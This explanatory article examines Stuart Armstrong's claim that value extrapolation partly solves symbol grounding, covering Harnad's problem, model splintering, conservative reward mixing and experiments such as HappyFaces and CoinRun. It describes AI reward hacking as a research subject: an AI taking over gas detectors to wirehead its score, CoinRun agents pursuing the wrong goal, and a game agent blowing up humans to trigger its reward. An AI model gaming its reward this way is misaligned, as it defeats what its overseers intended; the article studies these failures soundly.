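# Armstrong's claim that value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding

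## Symbol grounding and value extrapolation: what the terms mean

Symbol grounding is the problem of how the symbols inside a system come to refer to things in the world. On 12 January 2022, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in a short post that an AI able to extend its goals sensibly beyond its training data would also solve this problem, at least in part. His example was an AI trained on videos of happy humans, whose goal might turn out to be either happy humans or more videos.

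Symbol grounding is an old problem in cognitive science, and value extrapolation is Armstrong's own term. He also uses "grounding" in his own sense, so this section explains the older sense first.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad wrote about symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A programmer may read one token as "horse" and another as "animal", and in a well-built system such readings stay consistent throughout. But the program would run the same way if nobody read the tokens. Harnad compared their meanings to those of the words in a printed book, which depend on what is in the reader's head. He asked how meaning could be intrinsic to the system instead.

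Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each entry leads to more unknown words. He thought this was hard but possible for someone who already has a first language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language, whose position he took to be closer to that of a purely symbolic program. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) adds that the regress stops once the reader already knows enough of the defining words. Those first words must get their meaning from something other than look-up, almost certainly from a capacity, rooted in the senses and in movement, to pick out their referents (the things or concepts that the words refer to).

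Harnad's remedy was a hybrid system. It would hold sensory copies of its inputs, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and learn from these copies which features reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. It would then attach names to the learned categories and combine the names into more complex symbols. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for the learning step. He dismissed the simpler reply that one need only connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", because he thought finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of cognition.

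*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) restates Harnad's demand as a requirement that representations mean something independently of any outside interpreter, and notes that he aimed it only at symbolic AI. An AI that learns from videos already has some of the sensory contact that Harnad prescribed, but its sensory data may fit two referents equally well.

### Armstrong's empirical definition

In an early post, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong complained that most work on symbol grounding looked at how symbols might, in theory, be grounded, instead of whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature. Armstrong's simpler explanation was that its internal variables correlate poorly with temperature.

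*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) shows why symbol grounding matters in practice. A detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, would be useless. A short text in both Linear A and English would serve as a key and make the whole encyclopaedia usable, although the encyclopaedia would contain the same amount of information (in the technical sense of entropy) as before. No short key could do this for a random text of the same length, because any key that made it informative would have to contain the information itself. The short key works for the encyclopaedia because its author and reader have symbols grounded in the same world.

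The same post contains a formal condition. Let A be the agent whose symbol is in question and B an observer. Write f\* for B's estimate of A's symbol, and f for B's own symbol for the same thing. B considers A's symbol perfectly grounded if, for every history h of observations that B might have and every value n,

Q(f\* = n | h) = Q(f = n | h),

where Q is the probability that B assigns. In words, B never expects A's reading to differ from B's own best estimate. Armstrong called this far too strong. If the symbol stands for the number of people in a room, B should trust A's count when A is in the room and B is outside, and should not when their positions are reversed. Working out when another agent's symbols deserve trust is then a messy empirical job, much like ordinary human judgement of what other people know.

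Armstrong later restated the definition without a formula. A symbol is grounded to a referent if it is reliable enough, across a wide variety of environments, for an observer to use it as evidence for that referent.

Armstrong gives the example of a room containing a digital thermometer and a well-equipped meteorologist who is trying to determine the room's temperature. Under normal conditions, the thermometer's readout and the meteorologist's estimate both match the true temperature. The readout stops matching it if someone puts the thermometer in a fridge or in the sun, where absorbed radiation makes it read too high, or if its power fails and it starts flashing 99.99. The thermometer cannot correct for these problems, but the meteorologist can move it, repair it, allow for the error, or find the temperature another way. Armstrong counts her estimate as grounded and the readout as ungrounded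 because her estimate stays correlated with the temperature in circumstances where the readout does not.

The next day the meteorologist is off duty and doesn't much care. When someone asks her about the temperature, she gives a vague impression that correlates poorly with the truth and is easily distorted. By the definition, her symbol is now ungrounded, even though she understands temperature as well as she did the day before.

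Armstrong saw two solutions. The first is to appeal to a counterfactual, that the agent's symbol would track the temperature if she wanted it to. The second is to examine her model of temperature directly, since she still knows how sunlight affects a thermometer even when she doesn't have one. He used the second to extend his definition, which now requires the agent's model of the symbol to be reliable and to serve as evidence for how the referent behaves.

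The extended test is harder to apply, because a model has to be located inside the agent or inferred from what the agent says and does, whereas anyone with a good instrument can check a verdict against the temperature. It also tests what an agent knows separately from what it aims for, so an AI with an excellent model of human happiness and no interest in promoting it would pass, just as the lazy meteorologist does.

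Armstrong summarises the classical notion as requiring the agent to understand what its symbol means and refers to. He holds that his original definition implies the classical one, since an agent that keeps track of temperature despite sunlight, fridges and power cuts has shown that it understands temperature. The converse fails because an agent can, like the lazy meteorologist, understand temperature without keeping track of it.

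Harnad would not have to accept the implication. He endorsed Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers that a native speaker could have written, without understanding a word. According to that argument, reliable performance does not prove understanding. Armstrong's definition also depends on an observer, whereas Harnad demanded meaning that needs none. In the 2020 post, Armstrong himself imagined an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer could label that combination "cold", predict the temperature from it, and judge the agent's "cold" symbol well grounded, although the agent has no such symbol. He also conceded that some cases are a matter of judgement. If a trusted colleague lies to the meteorologist and she adjusts her estimate the wrong way, one may call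 that a lack of understanding or an honest mistake.

Armstrong's January 2022 claim is most naturally read as using the empirical definition of symbol grounding. Whether it also holds under the classical definition is a separate and harder question.

### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong's other set of terms concerns how concepts and goals, like the thermometer, can fail when circumstances change. He describes a model of the world as a set of features, a set of environments in which the model is meant to hold, and a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In the ideal gas model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are those near standard temperature and pressure, and the ideal gas law supplies the predictions. The more accurate van der Waals equation adds a feature, the volume that the molecules themselves occupy,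 which differs from one gas to another. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure used to be a single situation but is now several, such as a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, so an instruction written for "a litre of gas" may no longer settle what to do.

With Rebecca Gorman, his regular collaborator, Armstrong later separated four terms that the two of them had been running together:

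- Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts from one model of the world when the AI moves to another model.
- Value splintering is what happens to a value, goal or reward function (a rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the AI is trying to achieve) when model splintering makes it invalid.
- Concept extrapolation is extending a concept from one model of the world to another.
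- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, preference, goal or reward function.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to measure and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. "Brain death" is the extrapolated concept, and it may need extending again if doctors learn to repair brains.

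Armstrong gave a more exact test for when a reward function splinters. Suppose every object an AI meets in training is either a red, smooth cube or a blue, furred egg, and its reward is the number of red objects. An AI that also detects shape and texture could extend this reward as a count of red things, of smooth things, of cubes, or as any weighted average of the three. All of these give identical scores in training but different scores once a red, furred cube appears, and the reward has then splintered. Armstrong restricted the test to "natural" extensions, because otherwise "red objects, except that one over there" would also qualify and every reward would splinter at the slightest change in the world. He explained "natural" largely in terms of simplicity, and admitted that his definition used many loose words. This looseness affects any method that has to list the possible extensions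 of a goal, because the list depends on what counts as natural.

One reader objected that an AI can go wrong without changing its model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will learn to classify by colour, and will fail on a white cat while still using the same features. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if insights about one case might apply to the other. His later use of "splintering" is broad enough to cover both, and Franklin and colleagues treat it as a variation on the familiar problem of machine learning systems struggling with data unlike their training data.

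Wireheading, the term that links this vocabulary to that of grounding, means gaining reward by controlling its measurement instead of producing what the measurement was meant to track. In Armstrong's example, an AI is rewarded for lowering the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as reported by detectors spread over the Earth's surface. Normally the reward depends on the actual concentration, but if the AI takes control of the detectors, it can earn a perfect score without changing the atmosphere. An earlier post, *Defining AI wireheading*, defines the term as taking over a measurement channel much smaller than the intended goal, such as a set of barometers when the goal concerns the whole atmosphere. An AI that manipulates the world on the same scale as its goal is not wireheading by this definition, though its behavior may be just as unwelcome.

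The detector case is an example of value splintering, because "less gas" and "lower readings" agreed in training and now disagree. The reading is also a symbol that is no longer good evidence for its referent, like the thermometer in the fridge. Correctly extending the goal to a world where the AI controls the detectors would deal with both problems, which makes Armstrong's claim plausible at first sight.

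### The difference from coherent extrapolated volition

Readers of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, the post in which Armstrong announced his company, noted that "value extrapolation" sounds like coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One asked what progress the field had made in a decade if this was the same idea. Armstrong replied that coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates the person. It takes the values people would have if they were smarter, knew more and had more self-control, so defining the idealised person determines the values. He had criticised the proposal before, mainly because he thought the idealising process could drift into bad outcomes and get stuck there.

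Armstrong said that value extrapolation extends features and concepts from one model to another, and that an AI could begin doing this without knowing any human psychology, or even that humans exist. He made the January 2022 claim about value extrapolation, but said he would never write that coherent extrapolated volition partially resolves symbol grounding, because it *needs* symbol grounding. An AI cannot work out what an idealised person would want until its symbol for "person" refers to people.

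This distinction is fair, and it is clear for cubes and eggs. It is less clear for a concept like happiness, where observation alone may not be enough to determine which extension is right. Armstrong (2026) has since made much the same point in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, writing that extending values involves moral choices that "don't come free from mere observations". Those choices require somebody's judgement. When a reader of the co-founding post asked whose, given how differently people extend their values, Armstrong answered that the aim was to find a solution acceptable to one given human and then generalise from there.

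### The research programme

Armstrong made the claim partway through a longer effort. He had already introduced model splintering when he published the Linear A post on 23 November 2020. He and Gorman co-founded Aligned AI, a company based in Oxford. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation launched in February 2022 to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation. The launch came about a month after the January 2022 post.

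In his announcement, Armstrong called value extrapolation necessary and almost sufficient for alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values). The business plan was to start by selling alignment as a service for more limited AIs, on the theory that companies would pay for algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations and that ask for guidance in ambiguous cases. Some readers were enthusiastic. Others who knew his work complained that he had not explained what was new, and one pressed him on how anyone would know the problem was solved. He proposed a mixture of tests on cases people can check, adversarial probing, inspection of the AI's internals and better theory, and agreed that this mixture was not very novel.

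By September 2022, when Armstrong discussed the work on the interview podcast AXRP (*Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022), the broader term "concept extrapolation" had become more prominent. His examples included what happens to the concept of "mass" when an AI learns special relativity. The primer followed in 2023.

In August 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject under the name "value generalisation" and asked for help and funding for a new research programme or company. Under his plan, an AI should recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that bears on its values, work out which features matter there, and then reach a good decision. *Value generalisation 2*, the second post of the series, treats symbol grounding as one ingredient of the "strong generalisation" that humans have and, in his view, current language models lack. He now describes grounding failures as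 failures to extend an initial match between a symbol and its object. This description makes the 2022 claim nearly true by definition, whereas the original post tried to support it with an argument about two reward functions.

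## The argument from videos of happy humans

Armstrong's January 2022 argument starts with an AI trained on videos of happy humans and takes five steps:

1. The videos fit both R1 ("make humans happy") and R2 ("make videos of happy humans").
2. The AI generates R1 as a candidate, meaning a reward function that fits the training data and that the AI keeps under consideration.
3. The AI applies "a suitable diminishing return" to every candidate, so that each further gain on a candidate counts for less than the one before.
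4. The AI therefore acts to make humans happy, even if it also fills the universe with videos.
5. So solving value extrapolation solves symbol grounding, "at least in part".

Armstrong would rather the AI maximised R1 alone, but he argues that things turn out well even if it never settles on R1. In a footnote he calls the example a "massive over-simplification" of what it would take to define "happy". The simplification matters even within the example, because he describes R1 as either more happy humans or more humans happy. An AI pursuing more happy humans might create new people and neglect the existing ones, so the conclusion that it will "make us happy" depends on the second reading.

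Symbols come up only in the last step of the argument. The earlier steps are about what the AI would do, and they can fail for reasons unrelated to symbols. One commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, thought the argument made grounding look like a non-problem instead of solving it.

### The older worry about smiling faces

The example comes from an old dispute. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent recogniser would outperform any human and would not be fooled by molecular pictures. Yudkowsky defended his prediction in *Magical Categories* (2008).

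Yudkowsky answered that the training labels do not determine whether a molecular smiley-face counts as a smile. Suppose people label photos of smiles as positive and photos of frowns, cats and boats as negative. A rule that counts the smiley-face as a smile fits those labels perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes it. The AI adopts one or the other depending on how it generalises, and that may not be the rule that matches what people want. A later version in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that the AI would seem to work at first, since a weak AI can only produce smiles by making existing people smile.

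Armstrong accepts that the data fit more than one goal. He proposes that the AI need not pick the right one, provided it keeps the right one among its candidates. But Yudkowsky also considered an AI that had learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles, and predicted that it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. "Make human faces smile" fits the training videos too, and it is a much more harmful goal to keep alongside R1 than R2 is.

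### Generating candidates and choosing among them

Armstrong restated the argument in April 2022, after explaining his research to eighteen people in a row at a conference in Oxford. Once the AI has both candidates, he wrote, it can get feedback on which is correct, or it can maximise a conservative mix, a combined goal with diminishing returns to each candidate. His example was

R = log(R1) + log(R2).

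Maximising this would produce many videos of happy humans and many happy humans. Armstrong conceded that there would be many more than two candidates in practice, but expected the simplest to fall into two rough groups, one defined over the video feed and the other over the humans in it.

The restatement divides concept extrapolation into generating possible extrapolations and then choosing among them. Armstrong concentrated on generating them, partly because it has to come first and partly because there may be no clear choice afterwards, as with the right extrapolation of "liberty". He already counted generating R1 as a good success. In September, he said on AXRP that the problem is mostly solved once an AI hesitates between videos of happy humans and actual happy humans. He noted that most machine learning methods produce a single candidate. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but he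 called this "a bit of a cheat" because they start from a prior that somebody has already supplied.

This depends heavily on the AI generating R1 and taking it seriously, which is a separate question. The formula also assumes that the AI has explicit reward functions to add together, but many trained agents have only a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Armstrong thought policies were easier to learn but rewards were easier to mix, and he was unsure which would make the better algorithm.

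Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, liked the restatement and was cautiously optimistic about generating several hypotheses and noticing when they conflict, but he was much more confused about what should happen next. One of Armstrong's examples was a classifier meant to find collapsed lungs in X-rays, which had instead learned to find chest drains, a treatment for collapsed lungs. Ideally it would produce both classifiers and ask its programmers which one they wanted. This is fairly easy with images because the programmers can look at them. Byrnes imagined an advanced AI in which one inscrutable abstract concept diverges from another, and he didn't know how anyone would write code to ask a human about that. The AI could use its intelligence to work out how to ask, if it were motivated to learn what the human wanted, but Byrnes pointed out that asking would then no longer be a safety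 check on that motivation.

On AXRP, Armstrong called asking humans a stopgap for current systems that is "ultimately not going to work" for AIs much smarter than humans. In *Value generalisation 2* he still wants AIs to consult humans, ideally with enough context for them to give a useful answer. Byrnes's difficulty remains, since an AI that can frame the question well has already done much of the extrapolation. If the AI cannot ask a useful question, the proposal relies on the conservative mix to keep R1 from being ignored.

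### Why diminishing returns matter

Armstrong analysed the effect of diminishing returns in 2019, using a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One possible reward function gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right square. An unrewarded square lies between them. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward being correct and 49.9% to the right, and it can't learn more.

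A turn on the left is then worth 0.501 in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499, and each crossing wastes a turn in the middle. The robot therefore goes left and stays there forever, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right-hand reward irrelevant.

Armstrong argued that this isn't a mistake in this setting, though it looks like one. Someone who wants the robot on the right, and doesn't yet know which reward will turn out more probable, has an even chance of getting everything if the robot backs the more probable reward. If the robot shuttles back and forth, that person is guaranteed less than half. The gamble is therefore better if value is proportional to turns.

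He concluded that people fear this kind of single-mindedness because their own values aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. So he changed the rewards. After the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there earns

1/(log(n) + 1)

instead of 1. He also added a discount rate, which one can read as a small chance that the experiment ends each turn. (Without it there is no optimal policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on one square and then infinitely many on the other.) With these changes the best policy visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the two probabilities are, provided neither is zero. However long the robot has stayed on the left, another turn there eventually becomes worth less than crossing over.

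The analysis assumes that the robot cannot find out which reward is correct, so mixing is meant for uncertainty it cannot resolve. One commenter noted that an AI that can find out should usually do so before committing to a proxy, and Armstrong agreed.

### Dividing one unit of resources

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Armstrong's own, makes the conservative mix more concrete. Suppose the AI has one unit of resources. It spends x on R1 and 1 − x on R2, and its score on each is proportional to what it spends. If it gives the candidates weights w1 and w2, it maximises

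w1·log(x) + w2·log(1 − x).

The slope of this expression is w1/x − w2/(1 − x). Setting the slope to zero gives

x = w1/(w1 + w2).

Each candidate receives resources in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, each gets half, and with a weight of 1%, R1 gets 1%. Maximizing a linear mix, w1·x + w2·(1 − x), would instead give everything to the heavier candidate, so R1 would get nothing whether its weight was 1% or 49.9%.

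The logarithm also deals with another problem Armstrong listed in 2019, which is that the goal people really want may be harder to achieve than its rivals. Suppose a unit of resources scores a thousand times as much on videos as on happiness. With a linear mix, the resources would go to videos unless R1 had a thousand times the weight. The factor of a thousand only adds a constant, log(1000), to the logarithmic mix, so the split of resources doesn't change.

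Whether 1% is enough depends on how large the total is. One per cent of a galaxy might provide lavishly for everyone alive, but a hospital could not run on 1% of its budget. The calculation also assumes that nothing the AI does for R2 harms humans.

The word "suitable" in Armstrong's third step matters because not every kind of diminishing return gives R1 a proportional share. If the 2019 robot gives the right-hand reward a weight of only 1%, its first turn on the right is worth 0.01. A turn on the left is worth 0.99/(log(n) + 1), which stays above 0.01 until n reaches e^98, or more than 10^42 turns. The robot would visit both squares infinitely often if the experiment never ended, but with even a one-in-a-million chance of ending each turn, the experiment will almost certainly end before the first visit to the right. A reader of the 2019 analysis made the related point that the correct rate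 of diminishing returns may be hard to infer and that a wrong rate can bring back milder versions of the original problem.

### When the candidates conflict

In 2019 Armstrong attached conditions to his reassurance. The true goal has to be among the candidates, and the AI must not penalise it unduly, for example because it is complicated. He thought this would be the hardest thing to ensure. The candidates should also not conflict too directly with each other.

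Armstrong illustrated conflict by adding squares to the robot's world. If a square gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, its expected reward is about 0.6 a turn. Even the linear robot will settle there, which serves both goals reasonably well. If a square instead gives 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, its expected reward is about 0.7, and the robot settles there to the detriment of the right-hand goal. When a reader worried that limited resources would usually set goals against each other, Armstrong replied that much of the economy works to mutual benefit under limited resources. He said the real trouble comes from antagonistic goals, where a win for one is a loss for the other. Diminishing returns soften competition over limited resources, but they can't resolve this kind of antagonism.

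Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that he always will. Another is that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. After that point the two goals are exact opposites, so mixing them allows no trade that benefits both.

Armstrong answered that conservative combination was "more a placeholder than a full method", and agreed that it doesn't really work for strictly antagonistic values. Making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, since an AI with enough resources can provide more of both, but a goal of extreme suffering doesn't. The resource formula supports this, because it gives any candidate with a 1% weight 1% of the resources, which would be a small loss if they went to videos but horrifying if they went to torture.

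Armstrong said of the blockchain case that there was no evidence Filan's wishes would reverse, and that an AI should ignore such extrapolations just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that a law of nature will flip tomorrow for no reason. He first suggested that odd extrapolations would cancel out, since each one that reverses a value is matched by another that doubles it. Filan objected that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, which would leave the AI indifferent. Armstrong then appealed to a prior that favours simple goals, to the fact that human values in general don't behave this way, and to people's preferences about their own preferences.

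These are good reasons to throw out the blockchain candidate. But applying them means ruling out some candidates before mixing the rest, and Armstrong accepted that the AI would have to filter out the crazy extrapolations. He also hoped to find a formula that identifies wireheading without reference to human values, and gave this about 40% odds. Such a formula might remove R2 altogether. It is less clear that any of these filters would remove "make human faces smile", which is simple, fits the videos and involves no sudden reversal.

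Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, brought up Pascal's mugging without explaining the connection. In that thought experiment, a stranger makes a wildly improbable promise of a reward so vast that an expected-value calculation favors handing over one's wallet. One possible worry is that a far-fetched candidate with enormous scores could dominate the mix. Logarithms largely prevent this, because multiplying a candidate's scores by a constant doesn't change the split. Another possible worry is that logarithms create a similar problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the AI would give up almost anything to keep even the least plausible candidate from scoring zero. Cannell may also have meant something else.

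Armstrong has since tried several mixes in a toy experiment, described in *Value generalisation value correction*. In a simple video game, small humans enter from the left and have to leave on the right before they expire. The player can make them drill through obstacles or blow them up. Blowing one up brings up a large yellow frowning face, while a yellow score bar grows whenever a human escapes. The agent learned its reward from labelled recordings of good play, but it mostly learned to value the growing yellow bar. The large yellow face triggered this reward even more strongly, so the agent blew up every human it could.

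The agent then compared its own high-reward scenes with those in the recordings and found them very different. It trained a second reward function that treated the suspicious scenes as low-scoring, which left it with a faulty candidate and a corrected one. Armstrong tested different ways of combining them:

- Maximising whichever reward was lower, a more cautious rule than adding logarithms, saved nearly everyone.
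- An equal mix, after rescaling, did middlingly and was unstable in training, because saving the humans and exploding them pull in opposite directions.
- Giving the faulty reward half the weight of the corrected one worked almost as well as the cautious rule, and giving it double the weight was disastrous.

This is one small game, and the mixes were not necessarily logarithmic. But the happy-videos example leaves out cases like this one, where the wrong candidate rewards killing the people whom the right one rewards saving. The result here depended heavily on the weights and the mixing rule.

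A reader who reran the experiment found that even the corrected reward did not track rescues. When the bar grew without a rescue, the corrected reward responded about as strongly as the faulty one (0.597 against 0.578), and when a human escaped while the bar stayed frozen, it hardly responded at all. The reader explained that the agent's own play never contained a rescue without a moving bar, so the added negative examples could remove an unwanted behavior but not teach the concept. Adding as few as 40 altered frames that showed a rescue with a frozen bar, labeled as positive, improved both results. So in the original experiment, the agent had learned to save nearly everyone even though the intended goal was not among its candidate goals.

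## Whether the AI would consider the intended goal

The conservative mix gives each candidate resources according to its weight, so the argument works only if R1 is among the candidates and has enough weight to matter. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, disputed this premise in a comment on the January 2022 post. He thought the argument might work in a tiny world model with two hypotheses, but that a high-dimensional model would have exponentially many, so happy humans would get an exponentially small weight.

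### How small the weight could be

Quintin Pope replied that "happy humans" must also have exponentially many variants. The outcome depends on the total weight of all the hypotheses whose fulfilment makes humans happy, and he thought training on happy videos would plausibly put enough weight on them to produce a fair amount of happiness. The logarithmic mix allows these weights to be added. If the same spending x satisfies two variants, then w1·log(x) + w2·log(x) equals (w1 + w2)·log(x).

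A third commenter, JBlack, accepted Pope's point only if the model's extra dimensions are irrelevant to happiness. If they are relevant, the whole space of hypotheses grows much faster than the happy part of it. JBlack thought even irrelevant dimensions were risky, because they spread the training data more thinly, leaving many more hypotheses consistent with it.

A toy calculation (not from the exchange) shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a hypothesis is a list of 100 yes-or-no settings, every list has equal weight, and humans end up happy only if 20 particular settings are correct. There are 2^80 variants in which humans are happy, as Pope expected, but they make up only 2^-20 of the total, about a millionth. If all 100 settings matter, that share falls to 2^-100. An AI using the resource formula to divide up the mass of the Sun would give R1 about a third of the Earth's mass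 in the first case and about a kilogram and a half in the second.

Nobody in the exchange estimated how many settings matter. Equal weights are also unrealistic, since any learning algorithm gives some hypotheses more weight than others. One common idealisation halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. If R1's description were 20 bits longer than R2's, which is less than three typed characters, R1 would have about a millionth of R2's weight. R1's weight therefore depends heavily on how much an AI has to add to its existing picture of the world to describe R1.

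### Armstrong's case that R1 is easy to find

Armstrong thinks it has to add very little. On AXRP in September 2022, he conceded that R2 will always be the best explanation of the training data, because it fits perfectly. But an AI's world model, if it is good, already includes humans who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad. He argued that fitting the videos to those humans is much easier than fitting them to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a "strong belief" and said he had "not proven" it.

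Armstrong is probably right about Jupiter's moons, but they are a weak alternative to R1. The stronger alternatives are other things that go with happy people on film, such as smiles, laughter, or a camera operator who likes cheerful subjects. Some of these are at least as easy to describe as R1. His comparison makes it likely that R1 ranks high among the hypotheses, but it doesn't establish how much weight R1 gets.

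Armstrong was also unworried by the number of possible extrapolations. Adding atoms to a room makes the number of possible arrangements grow very quickly, he said, and physicists cope by simplifying and using statistics. He saw no reason why the same approach couldn't work for values. But physicists know which differences between arrangements they can ignore, whereas with values somebody first has to judge which differences matter.

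The formula for wireheading, to which Armstrong gave 40% odds, would remove R2 and similar goals. If wireheading goals held 99.9% of the weight, excluding them would multiply R1's share by a thousand. That would raise a share of 2^-20 to about 0.1%, but a share of 2^-100 would still be negligible. Armstrong hoped that once R2 was gone, the next strongest candidate would be close to what people want, at least if the world didn't change too much.

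Another commenter, Jon Garcia, proposed changing the AI's biases so that it treats a rewarding stimulus as evidence that something valuable has happened. The AI would see smiles as good because good mental states produce them. This requires a generative model, which explains sensory data by hidden causes, and the values must be attached to those causes. Garcia thought that networks that map sensory data directly to values, as most current ones do, can only learn shallow heuristics. He would also favour hypotheses in which the mental states of other agents predict both the videos and their labels. R1 is such a hypothesis, whereas R2 involves only video files and something to play them.

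Unlike the wireheading formula, Garcia's proposal would also count against "make human faces smile". But a video has a chain of causes, from a person's mood through the face and the camera to the file, and a preference for hidden causes doesn't determine where in the chain to stop. Garcia proposes stopping at the mental states of other agents. That seems sensible, but it means the designers supply much of what the AI was supposed to work out.

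### Using unlabelled data to separate features

Armstrong's work on image classifiers suggested a different way to reduce the number of hypotheses. His simplest example is double MNIST, which places one handwritten digit above another. The training images show either a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features that could be used to classify these images, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used, so there are hundreds.

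Unlabelled images can show which of these features are worth separating. If the AI sees many images with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it instead sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate left from right. The AI therefore needs to consider only the hypotheses that fit its labels but disagree on the new data. This is a partial answer to Wentworth, but it also means that the AI needs to see, or at least imagine, situations in which happy humans and videos of them don't occur together.

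In 2022, Aligned AI built a benchmark called HappyFaces based on this idea. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images the word always matches the face, so the labels don't determine whether the task is to read expressions or text. The unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and one for text, and its score is their average accuracy on a balanced set of images.

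The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the face conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the algorithm has fewer conflicts to learn from. The chance level is 0.75 rather than 0.5, because an algorithm that learned only to read the text, and used that for both classifications, would score 1 on text and 0.5 on expressions.

Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, which Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). DivDis trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data while pushing their predictions on unlabelled data to be statistically independent, so it tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50%. Aligned AI tuned a variant of its method for low mix rates, and the best scores in the comparison were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

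These are good scores, but HappyFaces gives the algorithm the number of features to find, two, in advance. One reader pointed out that ordinary clustering could sort the images into four groups and build both classifiers from those, and that covering every possible split would take more than two classifiers. Armstrong said on AXRP that the number two reflects a human judgement about which features are important.

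*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) in effect formalizes Wentworth's objection. A sufficiently flexible yes-or-no classifier can label n new images in 2^n ways without contradicting its training data. A method that only looks for classifiers that differ from each other may therefore need exponentially many to get close to the right one. The paper also proves that 2n − 1 classifiers can all fail. For 1,000 new images, there is a set of 1,999 classifiers in which no two agree on more than half the images and none is right about more than half.

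Yet DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, often succeed with two classifiers. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the biases of the underlying network, which come from its architecture and earlier training. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement, and DivDis got worse when they increased the number to 64.

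Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy with D-BAT and a more elaborate one 56.7%, close to chance. With another set, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the elaborate one rose to 77.0%. These results count against any plan to find R1 by generating very many candidates. They are compatible with Armstrong's view that a good world model would put R1 near the top of the list, but suggest that its ranking depends on details designers can't easily check in advance.

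### CoinRun

Aligned AI next applied its method to an agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right. This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, as R1 and R2 would. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels.

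In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve it without any such levels in the reward data. Their agent used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which was then proprietary. After normal training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin.

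One version of the agent, which they called "prudent", maximised the average of the two. For the other, a human looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct one, which supplied a single bit of information. They then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
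| ACE agent pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The baseline is high because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 points, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The prudent agent beat it by 9.92 points and the agent with feedback by 16.20. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

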